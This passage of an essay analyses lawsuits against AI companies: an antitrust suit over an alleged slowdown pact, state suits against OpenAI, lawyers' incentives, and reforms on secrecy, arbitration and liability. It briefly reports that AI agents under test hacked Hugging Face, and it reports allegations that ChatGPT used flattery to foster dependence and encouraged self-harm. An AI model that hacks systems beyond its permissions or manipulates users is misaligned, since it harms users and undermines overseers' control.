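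Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is a heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI. If it takes a lawyer forty hours at $500 an hour, the $20,000 bill would be trivial for OpenAI but could be a month's budget for the nonprofit. Such groups can help one-shotters by filing briefs and talking to plaintiffs, but those that fear a subpoena may stop, and a list of precedents would not show this.

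### The subscribers' suit over an AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in San Francisco. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. The case could affect whether AI companies may cooperate on safety without government permission.

Levine (2026) describes the complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of progress. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the endorsements as acceptance. They also cite a working group that they say had been meeting since July.

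The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

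Their only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that a subscriber who pays the same price for a model that improves more slowly has been overcharged. If slower progress made a $20 subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. With 50 million subscribers, the loss would be $600 million a year, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion because antitrust law triples damages.

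The companies have several possible defences. Executives who agree with an essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything. The plaintiffs also concede that no slowdown had yet shown up in the products, which makes it hard to prove a loss. Safety may be a weaker defence than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement on shared safety tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to improve.

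The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and a magistrate judge has set a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had certified a class when Levine updated his account on 3 October, and no ruling on the merits has been reported since.

Settling would make little sense for these defendants. They could pay the four subscribers cheaply before a judge certifies a class, but other subscribers could still sue, and the companies' lawyers would still not know which safety talks were legal. A dismissal would help them more, especially if the judge explained what companies may discuss. The plaintiffs, who seem to be ordinary one-shotters, may already have had an effect without a ruling, because a company facing triple damages may hesitate to join more safety talks.

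### Strong opponents and long delays

These lawsuits don't show one-sided influence over the courts. State attorneys general are also repeat players, with permanent legal staff. If a state wins, its neighbours can copy the law that survived, and if it loses, its legislators can redraft the law to meet the judge's objections. The states won most or all of what was at issue in the four appeals over children's accounts and feeds. The AI companies also have conflicting interests, and Musk has fought OpenAI in court more extensively than most of its critics could afford to.

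But a company that eventually loses can still gain a lot of time. Ohio's parental consent law was due to take effect in January 2024. A judge suspended it that month at NetChoice's request, and the Sixth Circuit didn't side with the state until June 2026, so the companies avoided the law for more than two years. A delay that long would matter more for an AI statute, because the models it was written for might be obsolete before anyone had to comply. xAI got no delay in California, where the disclosure law has applied throughout the case.

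## Can the people who sue AI companies become repeat players too?

Galanter's remedy for the repeat player's advantage was for one-shotters to organise. A tenants' union can plan across a hundred evictions as easily as a landlord can. He also had in mind groups that sponsor lawsuits, such as the civil rights organisation NAACP, and bodies that manage many small rights together, such as ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters. ASCAP's German counterpart, GEMA, beat OpenAI in court in Munich.

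Galanter expected less from specialist lawyers. Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, explain why. A company can give up a good result in one case to get a better precedent for its later ones, but a lawyer with fifty clients can't tell one of them to refuse a good offer so that the other 49 get a better precedent. Galanter thought class actions might do more, but courts have since made them nearly unavailable for some mass injury claims, partly because the lawyers might sacrifice some class members to help others.

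### Who organises the plaintiffs?

By October 2026, OpenAI faced about 80 injury and state suits and 29 copyright suits in the United States, according to an unofficial count (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). Many of the lawyers for the injured people will sue AI companies again, even though most of their clients never will.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a private law firm, opened in 2021 to bring product liability claims against technology companies. It has worked on cases against the large social media companies, Character Technologies and OpenAI. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, calls its work "strategic litigation". Bernard and Hendrix report that it had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other firms before it helped to file four more on 14 October 2026. Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works,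 say that months of conversations with ChatGPT left them psychotic, and Tech Justice Law says they are now recovering. Unlike a teenager who has died, they can testify to a jury about what the chatbot did to them.

The firm and the advocacy group want somewhat different things. A firm paid a share of what its clients recover gains from a precedent that makes the other claims it handles more valuable. An advocacy group may want the precedent for its own sake, or the publicity.

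No single organisation backs all the claimants, unlike in the version of the fifty-claims example where the company lost its advantage. Edelson, a Chicago firm, represents both the Raines and the estate of Suzanne Adams, the two parties that opposed grouping the ChatGPT cases before one judge. A firm with an early and well-known case has a clear reason to want its own trial first. New firms also keep entering the competition. Matt Platkin, until recently New Jersey's attorney general, sued OpenAI in March 2026 on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman with severe psychiatric problems, only weeks after he opened his own firm (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

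This competition weakens each firm's interest in precedent. Suppose a firm has ten of the fifty later claims. A precedent favoring plaintiffs would raise the value of its clients' claims by $2 million, and with a one-third fee the firm would collect about $670,000 of that. The same precedent would cost the company $10 million, so the firm has some reason to try to shape precedent, but much less than the company has.

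Publishers and record companies don't have this problem, because they own their claims, can trade one off against another, and have money for appeals. But they sell content, so they may care more about a good price than a good legal rule, as when two of the three major record labels dropped their suits against Udio in return for payment and licences. The Authors Guild, a membership organisation that fought Google for ten years, is closer to what Galanter had in mind. It can't stop individual writers from accepting a settlement, though, and few could afford to turn one down.

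Lawyers for a class take their fee from what the class recovers. Suppose an AI company offers $1.5 billion, and the lawyers think a trial has a 60% chance of winning $3 billion, which makes it worth $1.8 billion on average. With a 7% fee, close to what the judge allowed in *Bartz*, the lawyers can have $105 million now or a 60% chance of $210 million after years of appeals, which they would have to finance themselves. Most would settle, with little regard for the precedent. Many class members would make the same choice.

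Litigation funders are investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds, and usually get nothing if it fails. They spread their money over many cases, so they could plan across them as an insurer does. But because a funder wants a return, it has reason to care about precedent only if it has also invested in similar claims.

Funding can still make a case harder to settle. Suppose a funder puts $5 million into a small publisher's suit and is entitled to the first $15 million recovered. If the AI company offers $16 million, the publisher keeps only $1 million and may prefer a trial, even though the funder would triple its money by settling. Funders look for large damages and a defendant that can pay, so a copyright class action suits them better than a libel claim by someone who lost a few customers. Federal courts have no general rule requiring plaintiffs to name their funders,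 so outsiders can't tell how many AI cases have them.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue in their own right under state law. At least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's outside lawyers are from Keller Postman, a firm that specialises in mass claims and earlier helped Texas win $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition, according to Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

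In August, Iowa led a group of fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI after AI agents the company was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The states told OpenAI to stop all such tests until it showed it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

Eight of the suits were filed on 14 October. The states share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each sued in its own courts. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

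| State | Filed in 2026 | Distinctive claims or demands |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Damages for Floridians; names Altman |
| Arizona | 14 October | Unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice |
| Arkansas | 14 October | Negligence, public nuisance and defective design; a children's privacy law |
| Iowa | 14 October | A separate count over tests of autonomous agents; higher penalties for harm to older people |
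| Montana | 14 October | A privacy law, over children's data and precise locations |
| Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | The shared consumer protection claims |
| Texas | 23 October | No access for minors; an outside expert to approve new models; names Altman |
| Oregon | 17 November | $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards |

The eight October complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They cite its age ratings, its nonprofit status and its allegedly broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Much of the evidence comes from whistleblowers and chat logs. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the rest. That complaint accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety and human oversight, and of hiding how it used flattery and a humanlike manner to make users dependent.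 It also alleges that the product itself is unfair because OpenAI released it without adequate testing or age checks. Another count alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers.

This approach avoids some of the hardest questions in the private cases. If OpenAI's advertising was deceptive, a court may not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and the state may not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. Arkansas also claims negligence and defective design, which raise more of those questions.

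The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). Texas wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted 100,000 children's accounts as one violation each, the total could reach $1 billion. Oregon is seeking twice that amount. *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) presents the suit as part of a wider campaign to protect children.

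OpenAI replies that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including break reminders. The company says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If that average is right, it weakens the comparison with social media addiction. But we can't learn much from an average about the few who talk to a chatbot for hours.

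In *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Opsahl (2026) reports several reasons the attorneys general gave for suing separately. Iowa's Brenna Bird said separate suits let each of them use their own state's consumer law. Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas thought it foolish to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills introduced hadn't had a committee vote.

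Suing separately also makes it harder for OpenAI to control which case comes first. If the company had a 70% chance of winning each of the eight October cases, and the results were independent, it would have only about a 6% chance of winning all of them. The results won't be fully independent, because the evidence and arguments overlap so much. But if Iowa lost in its own supreme court, the ruling wouldn't bind a judge in Kansas, so the states risk less on any one ruling than they would in a joint suit.

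OpenAI will also struggle to bring the cases together before one federal judge. A company can often move a suit to federal court when the two sides are citizens of different states, but the law doesn't treat a state as a citizen of anywhere. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal law on large group lawsuits doesn't let a company move a suit to federal court when the state is the only plaintiff. OpenAI would need another basis for moving the cases, such as a claim that depends on federal law.

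### Can a company buy out a state?

While a grieving family can take a confidential payment and drop its case, an attorney general can't keep the money and normally has to explain the deal to voters and the press. The office also wants to show that the company has changed, so it has less reason to accept cash alone. And because each state's claim covers all its residents, settling with one state costs far more than settling with one family.

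States still settle often, as 52 attorneys general did with Meta. Kobach's examples of how states cooperate, tobacco and opioids, both show what states gain and give up by settling. In 1998 the tobacco companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their advertising. The states got money and restrictions they might never have won in court, but appeals courts seldom ruled on their legal theories.

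Oklahoma tried the alternative in its opioid case. It settled with the drugmakers Purdue and Teva in 2019, then took Johnson & Johnson to trial and won $465 million. In 2021 the state's supreme court threw out the award, holding that public nuisance law doesn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The ruling gave other companies a precedent they could cite in other states. Arkansas has made a public nuisance claim against OpenAI, so it may face the same argument.

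An attorney general who expects to leave office soon may also prefer a quick settlement to a ruling in five years. A state that wants compensation needs a defendant that can pay, and *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* already argues that lawyers must consider what would happen if OpenAI went bankrupt. Many states hire outside lawyers for a share of the recovery, and those lawyers have the same reason to settle as class-action lawyers.

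Political interests can affect whom a state sues. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI eleven days before the election in his U.S. Senate race. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Paxton had also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok and Roblox within the past year, and ten other states brought similar claims against OpenAI, so politics isn't needed to explain the suit. But becoming a repeat player doesn't make a state a neutral representative of everyone a chatbot might harm.

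### Do repeat-player lawyers serve their clients?

The lawyers who give one-shotters the advantages of a repeat player will probably meet the same defendants and judges again. They may come to value those relationships, and their own fees, more than any one client's result.

Burch and Williams (2017), in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, studied this in federal coordinated proceedings, where a judge usually appoints a few plaintiffs' lawyers to lead the litigation for all the plaintiffs. They examined all 73 product liability and sales practices proceedings that were pending on 14 May 2013 and had the necessary records. These covered about 312,500 lawsuits, and the oldest proceeding had begun 22 years earlier. Burch and Williams recorded every lawyer a judge had appointed to a leading role, then mapped who had worked with whom.

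Lawyers who appeared more than once held 767 of the 1,221 leading roles on the plaintiffs' side, or 62.8%. Fifty people held 30% of them. Defendants choose their own lawyers and often use different partners from the same firm, so individual defense lawyers reappeared less often, but firms that appeared more than once still held 82.3% of the roles on that side.

One group of cases inflates the plaintiffs' figure. A judge in West Virginia appointed the same 62 lawyers in four proceedings over pelvic implants. If those four count as one, the share held by repeat players falls to 54.9%, still more than half.

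The researchers then read the settlements. Thirty-four of these proceedings had ended in private deals outside a class action, but only ten of those had public terms, as Burch (2020) explains in a later presentation. The ten produced 13 settlements covering more than 65,000 federal lawsuits. Every settlement had at least one term that helped the defendant end the litigation for good, such as letting the company withdraw unless nearly all the plaintiffs accepted, or requiring lawyers to stop representing clients who refused. Nearly all the settlements also increased the lead lawyers' fees for work done on everyone's behalf. Each of the settled proceedings had at least one of the five best-connected lawyers among its leaders.

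Suppose a company is willing to spend $100 million to end a thousand claims. It could offer the plaintiffs $95 million and their lead lawyers an extra $5 million, or it could offer the plaintiffs all of it. Either offer costs the company the same, but the lead lawyers have a reason to prefer the first. In *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation*, Burch warns that judges give a few lawyers total control over all the plaintiffs' claims. Lawyers outside the leadership may hesitate to complain, because the leaders can influence their fees and their chances of being appointed in the next case.

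Burch and Williams don't show that clients did worse, and they say there is no workable way to test this because so few alternative settlement figures are public. Terms that end the litigation could help plaintiffs if the company pays extra for them. The 13 public settlements may also differ from the secret ones.

Bradt and Rave base their defence of repeat players on that possibility. In their view, plaintiffs buy legal services but also sell the defendant an end to the lawsuits. A company might pay $100 million to settle a thousand claims one at a time but $120 million to settle them all at once. Only lawyers who can bring nearly all the plaintiffs together can offer that. If ten firms compete to undercut one another, none of them can promise to end the lawsuits, so the company has no reason to pay the extra $20 million.

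Bradt and Rave also argue that coordinated proceedings solve part of the problem Galanter saw. Each plaintiff formally has a separate case and must consent to any settlement, so the proceedings avoid many of the objections that defeat class actions. In practice the lead lawyers run the cases together and can make some trade-offs between them, which allows the lawyers to litigate for favorable rules. Bradt and Rave admit the paradox that the same freedom lets lawyers sacrifice an individual client. They want judges to tell plaintiffs frankly whether an offer looks fair. They also suspect that defendants' lobbyists use the criticism of repeat players to argue for changes that would leave plaintiffs with weaker lawyers.

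Both sides could be right, because a client can get more than an inexperienced lawyer would have won but less than a loyal expert would have. When Burch and Williams write that these lawyers "play for rules", they mean standard practices about fees, appointments and settlement terms, not legal precedents. Nothing in their data shows plaintiffs' lawyers winning better precedents on what a manufacturer owes the public, and they note that appeals courts rarely review these proceedings.

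The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco carry a similar risk because a leadership team runs the plaintiffs' side there too. OpenAI could end most of the cases through private settlements that no judge reviews, though a court normally has to approve settlements of children's claims. An advocacy group such as Tech Justice Law may be more willing than a law firm to hold out for a ruling, but it shares its cases with firms that need to be paid.

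### Which interests does nobody organise?

A lawyer who works for a share of the recovery needs a claim that is worth more than it costs to bring. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people bad tax advice that costs each person $30. The total loss is $30 million, but nobody will sue over $30, and the company's terms may force each user into arbitration and forbid a class action. The states' complaints mention poor tax advice and harm to people's critical thinking, but far more of their text is about suicide and violence, which are much easier to explain to a jury.

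Many people whose work AI companies copied are in a similar position. Someone who posted drawings or reviews online for years without registering them usually can't claim statutory damages, and may be able to prove a loss of only a few dollars. The copyright organisations mostly represent professionals, and a settlement on their terms could leave amateurs with nothing.

Nobody in these cases represents satisfied users either. If Texas succeeded in barring minors from ChatGPT, a 16-year-old who uses it to learn chemistry would lose access too. OpenAI will make that argument in court, but only to the extent that it helps its own case.

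Risks that haven't yet hurt anyone are even harder to litigate. Private plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury, and in 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to sue for damages. A negligence claim also requires actual harm. If an AI company ran a reckless test and nothing went wrong, usually nobody could sue and no lawyer would earn a fee.

State attorneys general can go further, because many consumer protection laws let them act before anyone can prove an injury. Iowa and Texas have tried to address such risks, Iowa with a count over the testing of autonomous agents and Texas with a demand for an outside expert. But a deception claim depends on what the company told the public. A company that advertised its model as safe may have broken the law, but it would have a much better defence if it had openly warned that the model was dangerous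 before running the same test.

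## What policies could offset the advantage?

A company that expects hundreds of similar claims can gain by hiding what one claimant learned, sending claims to arbitration, settling before a court rules and making every lawsuit expensive. Most reforms address only one of these tactics. Some also work against each other, because a reform that helps more people get paid can result in fewer court rulings.

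### Keeping the facts public

In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she still hadn't been allowed to see her son's last words to a chatbot. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she said Character Technologies claimed the messages were confidential trade secrets. When a case like hers settles, lawyers for later families may never see the evidence either.

Florida has tried to limit this kind of secrecy since 1990. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act bars state courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", meaning anything that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Private agreements to conceal a hazard are void. Anyone substantially affected by the secrecy, including a news organisation, can challenge it. A company that wants to keep material secret must show a judge good cause. The judge then examines the material in private and releases only the part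 useful to the public.

Under this law, a chatbot maker that paid a family to hide a test showing that long conversations made the chatbot encourage self-harm couldn't sue the family for revealing it. But the Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011) found that lawyers seldom invoke the Act. They use it mostly in product cases, especially over cars, and rarely against private settlements. A plaintiff with a good offer has little reason to object to secrecy, and outsiders often don't know there is anything to object to.

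The Act would do little for authors or for a business libelled by an AI summary, because Florida's appeals courts have held that it doesn't cover purely financial harm. In 1992 a federal judge held that it doesn't apply in federal court, where Garcia sued.

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal version since 1990. The 2011 bill would have required judges to weigh the public's interest in health and safety information before approving secrecy, and barred courts from enforcing settlements that stopped someone from giving such information to a regulator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Sunshine in Litigation Act of 2011* (2011) lists hazards that secret settlements helped hide. General Motors quietly settled more than 200 cases over fires in trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks. The maker of a playground merry-go-round settled in secret for 13 years, and about 80 young children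 were seriously injured before regulators understood the danger.

Congress never passed the bill. The federal judiciary opposed the 2008 version because it bypassed the usual process for changing court rules, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Judiciary Opposes Bill Involving Discovery and Settlements*. The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* predicted that the bill would bring complex lawsuits to a halt and make it harder for some injured people to get good settlements. New York legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025, and it was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A07473* (2025).

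The best evidence on these predictions comes from California, which in 2018 restricted secrecy in settlements over sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 250,000 Los Angeles court filings from before and after the change. It found no sharp rise or fall in the number of lawsuits. The share of cases that lasted 18 months rose by 1% or 14%, depending on the comparison group. The average number of recorded filings and other events in a case's first 18 months fell by about two from 43.5, a drop that could easily be chance.

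Engstrom and colleagues had no data on settlement amounts, so they asked lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer, only one thought the law had weakened claimants' bargaining position, and he put the effect at "maybe 10%" of cases. Their answers are weaker evidence than the court records, especially since several interviewees said some lawyers ignored or evaded the law.

The California law may also have caused little disruption because it left companies much of what they wanted. They can still keep the settlement amount secret, and one company lawyer explained that a known figure "starts to set a market". The law doesn't apply until someone files a lawsuit or an official complaint. If a similar law had covered road deaths, Uber could still have settled in secret with Elaine Herzberg's family, because they hadn't yet sued.

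Federal judges in South Carolina went further in one respect by banning sealed settlements without exception from November 2002 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal judges adopt rule banning secret settlements*, 2002). Cases there continued to settle, and the number of trials fell. But the rule covers only settlements filed with the court, so most companies can avoid it by signing a private contract and asking the court to dismiss the case.

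Openness therefore seems to have few drawbacks, at least in the kinds of case researchers have studied. It would save the next claimant time and money, but it wouldn't set a precedent, because even a public settlement leaves the legal question unresolved.

### Keeping claims in court

Another mother, who testified as Jane Doe at the same Senate hearing, had also sued Character Technologies. Her case went to arbitration. She said the company was relying on terms limiting its liability to $100 that her son had supposedly accepted at 15.

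A 2022 federal law offers a model for preventing this. It lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they had agreed to arbitrate such disputes, as Perkins Coie's *New Law Ends Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Disputes* (2022) explains. It also lets them join a class action even if they had earlier promised not to. They can still choose arbitration.

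Some claimants prefer arbitration to court, perhaps because they want privacy or a quick result. Bloomberg Government's *Sexual Misconduct Plaintiffs Seek Arbitration Despite #MeToo Law* (2025) describes workers with this preference, even though Congress passed the #MeToo law partly because arbitration hides patterns of misconduct.

The 2022 law has also led to much litigation over its scope. By April 2025, four federal appeals courts had sided with employees on whether it can cover harassment from before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker-Friendly Circuit Rulings Grow With #MeToo Arbitration Law* (2025). Hillier reports in *EFAA Updates from the 9th, 6th & 2nd Circuits* that after four years judges were still working out how strong a complaint must be and disagreed about what happens to other claims in the same lawsuit. For example, if a worker alleges both harassment and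 unpaid overtime, the employer will want to send the overtime claim to arbitration.

A similar law for AI could cover deaths, physical injuries and all claims by children. Legislators would need to decide whether a claim for a wasted subscription fee could go to court with an injury claim. The law would stop a company from choosing which claims to arbitrate. It would not help authors, most of whom never agreed to arbitrate, and the company could still settle with Jane Doe once her case returned to court.

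### Getting a ruling when the parties would rather settle

A federal trial judge can already allow an appeal on a legal question before the case ends if the question could control the outcome, reasonable judges could disagree about it, and an early answer might shorten the case. The appeals court must also agree to hear it. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way. Character Technologies asked for the same kind of appeal but settled without getting a ruling.

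Congress could require appeals courts to accept such questions when trial judges send them. An early appeal has drawbacks, though. Ross and Thomson Reuters waited 19 months between the trial judge's 2025 ruling and the appeals court's decision, and a family suing over a death may not be able to wait that long. If the appeal comes before anyone has gathered evidence, the judges have to decide based on allegations. The parties can also settle before the appeals court rules.

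European courts have a broader version of this procedure. Any court in an EU country can pause a case and ask the EU's Court of Justice what EU law means, and the answer binds courts in all 27 countries. Even a first-level court can do this on its own initiative, without waiting for either side to appeal. In 2025 a Hungarian court used the procedure to ask whether Google's chatbot infringed a news publisher's rights by displaying its text.

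Some courts can rule even after the parties have settled. Lemley and Noti-Victor point out that the California Supreme Court has claimed this power for cases that settle after oral argument, if the legal issue matters to the public and is likely to come up again. They want other state courts to do the same. Federal courts can't, because the Constitution limits them to live disputes. If a case about whether ChatGPT is a product reached the California Supreme Court, OpenAI would have to settle before oral argument to be sure of preventing a ruling.

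The remaining gap in the rules on vacatur is that trial judges have more freedom than appeals courts to cancel their own rulings after a settlement. Lemley and Noti-Victor want trial judges to refuse every request to do so. Judges usually welcome a settlement because it saves work, but it saves much less once the opinion is written. Under this policy, a few cases would go through an appeal because the loser would have settled only if the ruling were canceled. That seems a small drawback, since the loser had the chance to settle before the ruling.

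Judges can also reduce what a company gains from winning a weak case by ruling narrowly, as Judge Chhabria did when he limited his decision in *Kadrey* to the thirteen authors who had sued. But a narrow ruling for a plaintiff helps fewer people, and every later claimant has to pay to argue the question again. Solow-Niederman wants legislators to notice which questions lawsuits handle badly and write public rules for those. Narrow rulings would give legislators time to write them.

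A public body can also bring a case to get a ruling, as the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, did after the pandemic closed businesses in 2020. Many of those businesses claimed on business interruption insurance, and insurers refused to pay. The Authority estimated that the dispute could affect 370,000 policyholders. A café owner could hardly afford to fight an insurer to the Supreme Court, and the insurer could have avoided a ruling by settling with any owner who tried.

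The regulator chose 21 sample policies, and eight insurers agreed to defend them. The two sides agreed on most of the facts in advance, so the judges could concentrate on what the policies meant. The regulator started the case in June 2020, mostly won in the High Court that September, and won more in the Supreme Court in January 2021, seven months after it started. Insurers have since paid over £1 billion in claims.

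Australia's tax office runs a permanent programme that pays the legal costs of taxpayers whose cases could clarify the law for many others. It can pay even if the taxpayer wins. But the tax office is a repeat player, and it decides which cases to fund. It takes advice from a panel that includes outside experts, but officials could still be reluctant to fund a case they expect to lose.

Test cases would suit some AI questions much better than others. A court could use an agreed description of how a chatbot works to decide whether it is a product, but it couldn't decide from agreed facts whether a chatbot caused a particular boy's suicide. A test case in the United States would also need a real dispute, so a public fund might pay a family to continue an existing one and compensate them for refusing a settlement. The fund would have to choose some families with strong evidence and some with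 weak evidence, or it would create its own selection effect. The British insurers also agreed to take part, perhaps because they wanted certainty and had to keep dealing with their regulator. AI companies have no federal regulator with comparable power over them.

### Reviewing deals that affect competitors

Lemley and Noti-Victor divide their remedies for anticompetitive acquiescence into four groups. The first is closer review of settlements. Judges already ask whether a class action settlement is fair to people who weren't in court, and Judge Chin considered Google's competitors when he rejected the Google Books deal. Lemley and Noti-Victor would extend this review to other settlements that may hurt competition and let outsiders comment on them.

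Lemley and Noti-Victor also want parties to disclose more of these settlements, and cite the drug industry as a precedent. Makers of brand-name drugs used to pay competitors to drop patent challenges and delay cheaper versions. Drug companies now have to report these agreements to the Federal Trade Commission, and Lemley and Noti-Victor say the harmful payments have become less common.

The second group of policies would stop private deals from shaping the law for everyone else, for instance by giving AI licences little weight in fair use cases. The third covers regulations that favour established companies. The last would ban collusive vacatur, payments to keep a competitor's drug off the market, agreements not to compete and buying a competitor to end its antitrust suit.

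These proposals would reach only part of the problem in AI. Lemley and Noti-Victor would limit mandatory review to fields such as intellectual property and antitrust, or to disputes between competitors, because they think an ordinary injury claim against a company poses little competitive risk. Even if they are right, the Character.AI settlements prevented an appeals court from deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. A judge would also never see OpenAI's licences with newspapers that hadn't sued it, unless Congress required the companies to report them as drugmakers do. Publishers would probably object to other publishers learning what they had accepted.

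### Making it worth suing

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers regardless of who wins. Suppose a plumber loses $20,000 in work because a chatbot falsely called her a thief, and a trial would cost her $100,000. Even if she were certain to win back the $20,000, suing would leave her $80,000 worse off than not suing.

Some laws, including many on civil rights and consumer protection, make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs. Under such a law, the plumber would need an 83% chance of winning to break even on her $20,000 claim. If the law also set minimum damages of $100,000, she would need only a 50% chance. But if whichever side lost had to pay the other's costs, as in England, she would need a 91% chance on the $20,000 claim. A rule that treats both sides equally can therefore make things worse for a one-shotter, who can't spread the risk over many cases.

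One-way fee-shifting mostly helps people with strong claims, and a company that cares about precedent will settle those. Settling can also let the company avoid paying the fees. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1986 that a defendant may offer a settlement on condition that the plaintiff gives up legal fees. In 2001 it held that, under many federal laws, plaintiffs can't collect fees if the defendant voluntarily gives them what they wanted before any judgment. California's courts are more willing than federal courts to award fees when a lawsuit causes the defendant to change its behaviour.

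Statutory damages can compensate people on a very large scale, as in Anthropic's settlement with authors. More moderate damages in that case might have led to a smaller payment but more legal precedent.

Since 2008, an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans has let people claim $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Thousands of people sued many different companies, and no single defendant could settle every case. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. But in 2023 it held that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingerprints. The next year legislators limited each person to one award. A similar law on AI would need such a limit from the start.

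Outside investors can also pay for lawsuits, but some senators want to regulate them more closely. A 2026 bill would make plaintiffs in federal class actions and coordinated proceedings reveal who funds them and on what terms, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Sens. Grassley, Tillis, Kennedy, Cornyn Introduce Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The institute belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the bill. Disclosure would help judges spot a funder who is blocking a reasonable settlement. The defendant would also learn how much money the other side has left.

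### The EU's new rules on defective products

A person who sues a company in Europe usually has far less power to demand documents than an American plaintiff. The revised EU Product Liability Directive changes this for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write the directive's rules into their own law.

The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed outside a business.

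If a 15-year-old in Lyon develops a diagnosed psychological illness after months of conversations with a chatbot and her family sues, they first have to show the court that the claim is plausible. The court can then order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests on long conversations, though only as much as is necessary and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

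The family must still prove that the defect caused the illness. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, they can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, but they must show that whatever they want presumed is at least likely. The company can present evidence to rebut any presumption.

These rules target the company's advantage in information, but they don't stop it from settling selectively. In the fifty-claims example, if a presumption raised a family's chance of winning from 45% to 55%, the company would settle, so the family would be paid but the court wouldn't rule on the case. However, European consumer organisations can bring collective claims under the directive, and they have more reason than a family to want a judgment.

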